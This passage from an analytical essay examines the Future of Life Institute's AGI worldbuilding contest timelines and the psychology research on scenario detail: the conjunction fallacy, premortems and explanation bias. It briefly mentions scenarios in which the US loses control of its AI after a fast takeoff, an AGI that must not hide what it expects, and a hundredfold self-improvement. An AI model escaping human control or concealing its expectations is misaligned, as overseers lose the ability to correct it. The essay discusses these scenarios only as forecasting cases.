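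| Hall of Mirrors | AI develops slowly | DeepMind keeps the only AGI in quarantine |
| Digital Nations | AGIs don't want to improve themselves without limit | Developers model them on the human brain |
| Crossing Points | AGI is too expensive for most people | Companies operate it under international rules |
| HARMONIC AGI Team | The AGI's basic method steers people away from danger | Councils examine it for almost 15 years |

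All eight rely on at least one favourable fact, but not all on the same one. Wagner, Mako Yass and Michael Vassar treated alignment as hard and were optimistic about something else. Wagner, for example, admitted that his new institutions spread too easily. Yass expected a dangerous AGI, but the researchers in his timeline look for a warning instead of waiting for an accident. This is close to what Kokotajlo asked for, except that the AGI must not hide what it expects.

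So the objection describes a general tendency well but doesn't predict which obstacle an author will remove. It is also less serious when an entry makes the favourable fact easy to find. Yass's appendix shows that his plan needs an AI whose knowledge people can decode, and a reader can ask engineers whether that is likely. Readers can't do this kind of check when an entry tells them only that its AGI is harmonious.

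Some entrants may not have deliberately chosen an easy condition. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries he read were about big companies and the climate, but he found little pessimism about alignment. He thought many contestants didn't know that alignment was a hard problem. Such contestants would have assumed safe AGI even in a contest with no required ending, so FLI's rules aren't entirely to blame. It would have helped them if FLI had explained the problem, but entrants who knew about it and avoided it needed stricter judging.

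### The ending and the dates

FLI required both a good ending and a yearly timeline, but the two affect an entry differently. The favourable facts come mainly from the required ending. They appear in Wagner's prompt answers and in the teams' interviews, which didn't have to cover every year, and Wagner's note of caution about luck concerns the same undated answers. If FLI had dropped the timeline and kept its ground rules, entrants would still have needed a reason why AGI hadn't ruined the world by 2045.

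A good ending still allows failures along the way. FLI ruled out major wars and other global catastrophes, but a treaty could collapse in 2031, a company could hide a dangerous experiment in 2034, and voters could throw out a government that had trusted its AI too much. The world of 2045 might even be safer because people had learned from these failures. Wood filled the 2020s with crises and still finished with a happy world. The authors therefore chose to include few lasting failures in the later years, perhaps encouraged by a format with room for only a few events a year.

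Yearly dates can make a favourable assumption easier to notice. In a prompt answer, an author can cover a decade by writing "AGI remained safe". A complete timeline needs at least 20 events and ten statistics for the same decade, and a reader can check them for laboratories that broke the rules or inspectors who caught them. In Wood's timeline, AGI improves itself a hundredfold in 2038. None of the 14 events in the following seven years involves a rival AGI or an attempt by people to limit the first one, and FLI's rule didn't require Wood to include either.

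A timeline can have dates without a required ending. Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a dated scenario that starts from the present and tries to forecast the next few years. The podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* describes the scenario's purpose as supplying the "transitional fossils" between a chatbot that can do little more than search the web and a possible superintelligence in 2028. *AI 2027* could still get the speed of takeoff wrong, but it didn't have to use a speed that led to a good world in 2045.

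## What research on scenario writing says about dates and detail

*AI 2027* and the contest timelines describe the future in great detail. Detail makes a future easier to picture, but each added event makes the whole less probable, because one more thing has to come true. Psychologists have studied how detail affects people's judgments of a possible future, and how explaining a future affects the person who explains it. No participant in the experiments below was asked for a year-by-year timeline, so the results apply only partly to the contests.

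### Why a longer story can seem more likely

An event together with its cause can't be more probable than the event alone, since the event might also happen for some other reason. People who judge the combination to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported that professionals commit it too. They had questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they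 would an ordinary average.)

The forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind about oil. They gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic price rise. In a similar test, 245 students in British Columbia thought a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people was more likely when the question named a Californian earthquake as its cause (3.1% against 2.2%).

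No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The people who read about Poland may also have learned of a way for relations to break down that the other group had overlooked. In that case the scenario helped them correct an estimate that would have been too low. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Similarly, a reader who has never connected prediction markets with arms control could reasonably think a treaty on AI more likely after reading Jackson Wagner's entry. But it would be a mistake to think Wagner's whole route to the treaty more likely than a treaty reached by any route at all.

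*Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong essay, uses the forecasters' error as a warning about futurists and advises readers to notice how many details a futurist adds to a prediction. A complete FLI timeline has at least 72 such details.

Details are especially persuasive when they suggest a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When they instead asked about two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and another who was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%.

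This complicates the first of the four checks, which is whether an entry names an earlier one as its cause. "After the Rotterdam shutdown, the EU requires a licence" gives a reader more to examine than "the EU requires a licence", but it is less likely to happen, even though it may well sound more likely. An author who explains every event could therefore mislead readers about how likely the events are more than one who only lists milestones.

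Some critics of such experiments think that participants take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet that didn't use the word. Students chose a sequence of colours that would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also appeared. Of those who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, apparently because it looked more typical of a mostly green die. Confusion over the word "probable" can't explain that choice. In FLI's contest, though, plausibility was one of the published standards, so a judge who rewarded a coherent but improbable story was following the instructions.

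Rewording a question can prevent many of these errors. In another version of the health survey, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers. The error rate dropped to 31% when students also estimated how many men were over 55 before estimating the combination, to 25% when they gave numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and to 11% when they did both.

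A contest could borrow this method by asking entrants to imagine 100 worlds that start like ours and to write down how many have an AI treaty by 2034, and how many have an accident in 2031 that leads to that treaty. FLI's data points were also numbers, but they described the imagined world, and entrants didn't have to estimate any probabilities. It is uncertain how much the method would help, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to provoke the error, so their rates don't show how often people make it elsewhere.

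### Forty-eight events at 90% each

If an author gives each of a timeline's 48 events a 90% chance and the events are independent, the probability that all 48 happen is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. Even if the author could be 99% sure of each event, which few people can be about anything in 2040, the whole timeline would have only a 62% chance.

A timeline that is almost certain to be wrong somewhere could still be mostly right. If each of the 48 events has a 90% chance of coming true, about 43 will do so on average. But the author may not notice that the chance of at least one failure is 99.4%, because each event has only a 10% chance of failing. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that scenarios are biased towards the success of a plan, which needs a series of likely steps, and against its failure, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways.

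The calculation changes when events depend on one another. The probability of a whole series is then

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

and so on to the last event. If earlier events make later ones more likely, the later factors rise above 0.9. In all three cases in the table, each event on its own still has a 90% chance.

| How the 48 events are related | Chance that all of them happen |
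|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.6% |
| Eight independent causes have five consequences each | 29% |
| They all happen or none does | 90% |

In the middle case, each consequence has a 99% chance if its cause occurs and a 9% chance if it doesn't, or 90% overall. The probability that all eight causes occur is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the probability that all 40 consequences then follow is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so the whole series has a 29% chance. No arrangement can raise that above 90%, because the series can't be more probable than any one of its events.

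So a connected history can be far more probable than a list of equally likely but unrelated events, and readers are partly right to find it more convincing. About 43 events still come true on average, but the failures come in groups, because when a cause doesn't occur, its five consequences usually don't either. In David Wood's timeline, for example, the D90 can't ban dangerous AGI in 2034 if the world's leading democracies never form the D16. A milestone list has no such weak points, so a reader can't learn from it which event to worry about most.

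### Readers who fill the gaps

Readers can also make a timeline more coherent than its author did. In four experiments with 240 participants, Kelly and Khemlani (2023), in *Temporal explanations*, found that people given conflicting information about when things happened preferred to think of an explanation that removed the conflict rather than reject one of the statements. Participants also committed a form of the conjunction fallacy.

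Wood's artificial wombs are "completely reliable" only a year after the first birth, which is a conflict of this kind. A sympathetic reader could reasonably explain it by assuming that years of animal trials had already proved the wombs safe, but that explanation would be the reader's own. Readers could likewise supply a link between two unconnected events in neighbouring years. A judge's impression that a timeline is coherent is therefore weak evidence that its author worked out the connections.

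### Looking back from a fixed outcome

FLI told entrants to treat the world of 2045 as given and explain it. Psychologists have tested a similar exercise, though people often misreport the best-known result. In 2007 Gary Klein, who developed a planning method called the premortem, wrote that imagining that a future outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at finding the correct reasons for it. He was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins's *The premortem* points out that the researchers found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but they didn't assess the quality of those reasons.

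The comparison that Collins describes also changes both the certainty of the event and its time frame. One version says the event has certainly happened, and the other says it may happen in the future. The 30% figure alone can't show which change made the difference. Separating them would take questions such as "The treaty is certain to hold until 2045. Why?", which looks ahead to a certain event, and "It is 2045, and the treaty may or may not have held. Why might it have?", which looks back on an uncertain one.

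FLI's entrants treated their good world as certain and looked back on it from 2045. Whether the certainty or the looking back is responsible for the effect, they should have thought of more reasons than people who merely wondered whether things might go well. But the experiment asked participants for reasons, so any benefit would show up mainly in answers to FLI's prompts, which also asked for them. Dating an event to 2033 doesn't make the 2045 world any more certain.

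Klein's premortem asks a team to imagine that its plan has already failed and to explain why. Collins summarises two experiments that tested it. In one, in 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Students who imagined failure lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. They also regained more confidence than any other group when they thought of solutions.

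The other experiment measured quality. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. An expert panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The researchers had based the task on a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' risks against what had gone wrong, which nobody can yet do for events in 2045.

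FLI's entrants imagined success, which tends to make people more confident of it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews experiments in which people explained how something might happen and then thought it more likely. In one from 1977, participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have, for example, contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. In another experiment, people who explained why they might succeed at solving anagrams became more confident that they would.

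The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and suggested why explaining an outcome makes people more confident in it. To explain the outcome, they temporarily assume it is true, then look for evidence that fits and read unclear evidence in its favour. As a result, they overestimate how well the outcome fits what they know. Under a simpler theory, which Hirt and Markman describe as the dominant one, people can recall the reasons they have just thought of for the outcome more easily than reasons against it.

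Either way, the effect could have helped FLI achieve its first goal, making people think more positively about the future, without giving them any new evidence. Mako Yass, for example, credited the contest with leading him to a possible solution to the geopolitical problem of AGI. He may have made a real discovery, or explaining a solution may have made it seem more promising, and we can't tell which from his account. But both Yass and Wagner published warnings about their own stories, so authors don't always end up expecting the futures they explain.

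In three experiments by Hirt and Markman, participants who explained two outcomes showed less of the bias than those who explained one, because they went on to consider further possibilities without being told to. This worked even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. An FLI timeline allows only one history, so its author is like the participants who explained one outcome. The 2026 worksheet's question about alternative paths comes closer to correcting this, if entrants answer with a path they find plausible.

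### Why imagined events are so typical

Many events in contest timelines are close to the first example that comes to mind, such as a family holiday on the Moon or a machine that writes a hit song. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) reports four experiments in which people imagined future events as more alike, and more typical of their kind, than past ones. It attributes this partly to the facts that constrain memory. Someone recalling last year's birthday has to include the power cut and the cousin who arrived on the wrong day, but can imagine next year's with just a cake and some friends.

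A rule that requires 48 events does not by itself give entrants real facts to work from. An entrant with several years left to fill will probably use whatever comes to mind first. Research can help, because a real production record or budget limits what an author can plausibly write next.

### An author who chose to use dates

One writer's experience suggests that writing a dated scenario can lead to research. romeo (2025), a member of the *AI 2027* team, spent three Sundays writing down how he expected AI to develop, though no contest required it. He says in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* that the exercise made him look into things in more detail and slightly changed his views.

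The clearest example is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips. In his story, China can mass-produce fairly advanced lithography machines by late 2027. He got this date by looking up when the Dutch company ASML had reached the same stages, estimating how far behind China was, and assuming China would now progress twice as fast as ASML had. After talking to experts, he moved this schedule from his middle estimate to about his 30th percentile, which means he gave China roughly a 30% chance of being that quick. He had also expected robot makers to get most of their training data from realistic simulated worlds, but now found other sources more plausible, such as paying people to wear cameras while they work.

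The date was useful here because he had calculated it from a rate of progress, so an expert could tell him that the rate was wrong. An entrant who just assigns flying cars to 2041 gives an expert no calculation to correct. It also helped that he did the reading and found the experts himself, and only he can say how much his views changed.

He learned part of his method at a workshop for *AI 2027*, where participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages. They chose how long each stage lasted, so a writer who expected a fast takeoff could give one stage to the 2030s and three to different parts of 2041. FLI's rule instead called for two events in every year. The organisers of the workshop also asked for events that affected whether and when superintelligence would arrive and how well things would turn out. They thought self-driving cars and AI-made films were fun to write about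 but less important.

Their standard for a finished scenario dealt sensibly with the conjunction problem. A writer had to believe that no other story with as much detail was more likely, but not that the story would come true. Critics could propose a different course of events, but removing content didn't count as an improvement, since that makes any story more probable. FLI could have applied the same standard to each step in a hopeful timeline, even though it had fixed the ending.

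romeo gave his own story two endings, which split in 2032. In one, AI improves quickly, and the United States wins the race but eventually loses control of its AI. In the other, progress is slower, and China wins and keeps control. He had to add that he didn't think China was any better at controlling AI. In his view, a fast takeoff favours the country that starts with more computing power and also leaves less time to make AI safe, so the American victory and the loss of control share a cause. Readers who saw only the two stories could easily have concluded that one country was safer than the other.

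He found the endings the hardest part to write and called them the weakest. They cover the years after superintelligence, when the trends he had relied on no longer helped. FLI's entrants had to write a timeline entry for every year after AGI, and most of them probably knew less about AI than he did. His own first attempt, at the workshop about 18 months earlier, hadn't been very good either. He thought he did better the second time because by then he had enough opinions about AI to fill a scenario.
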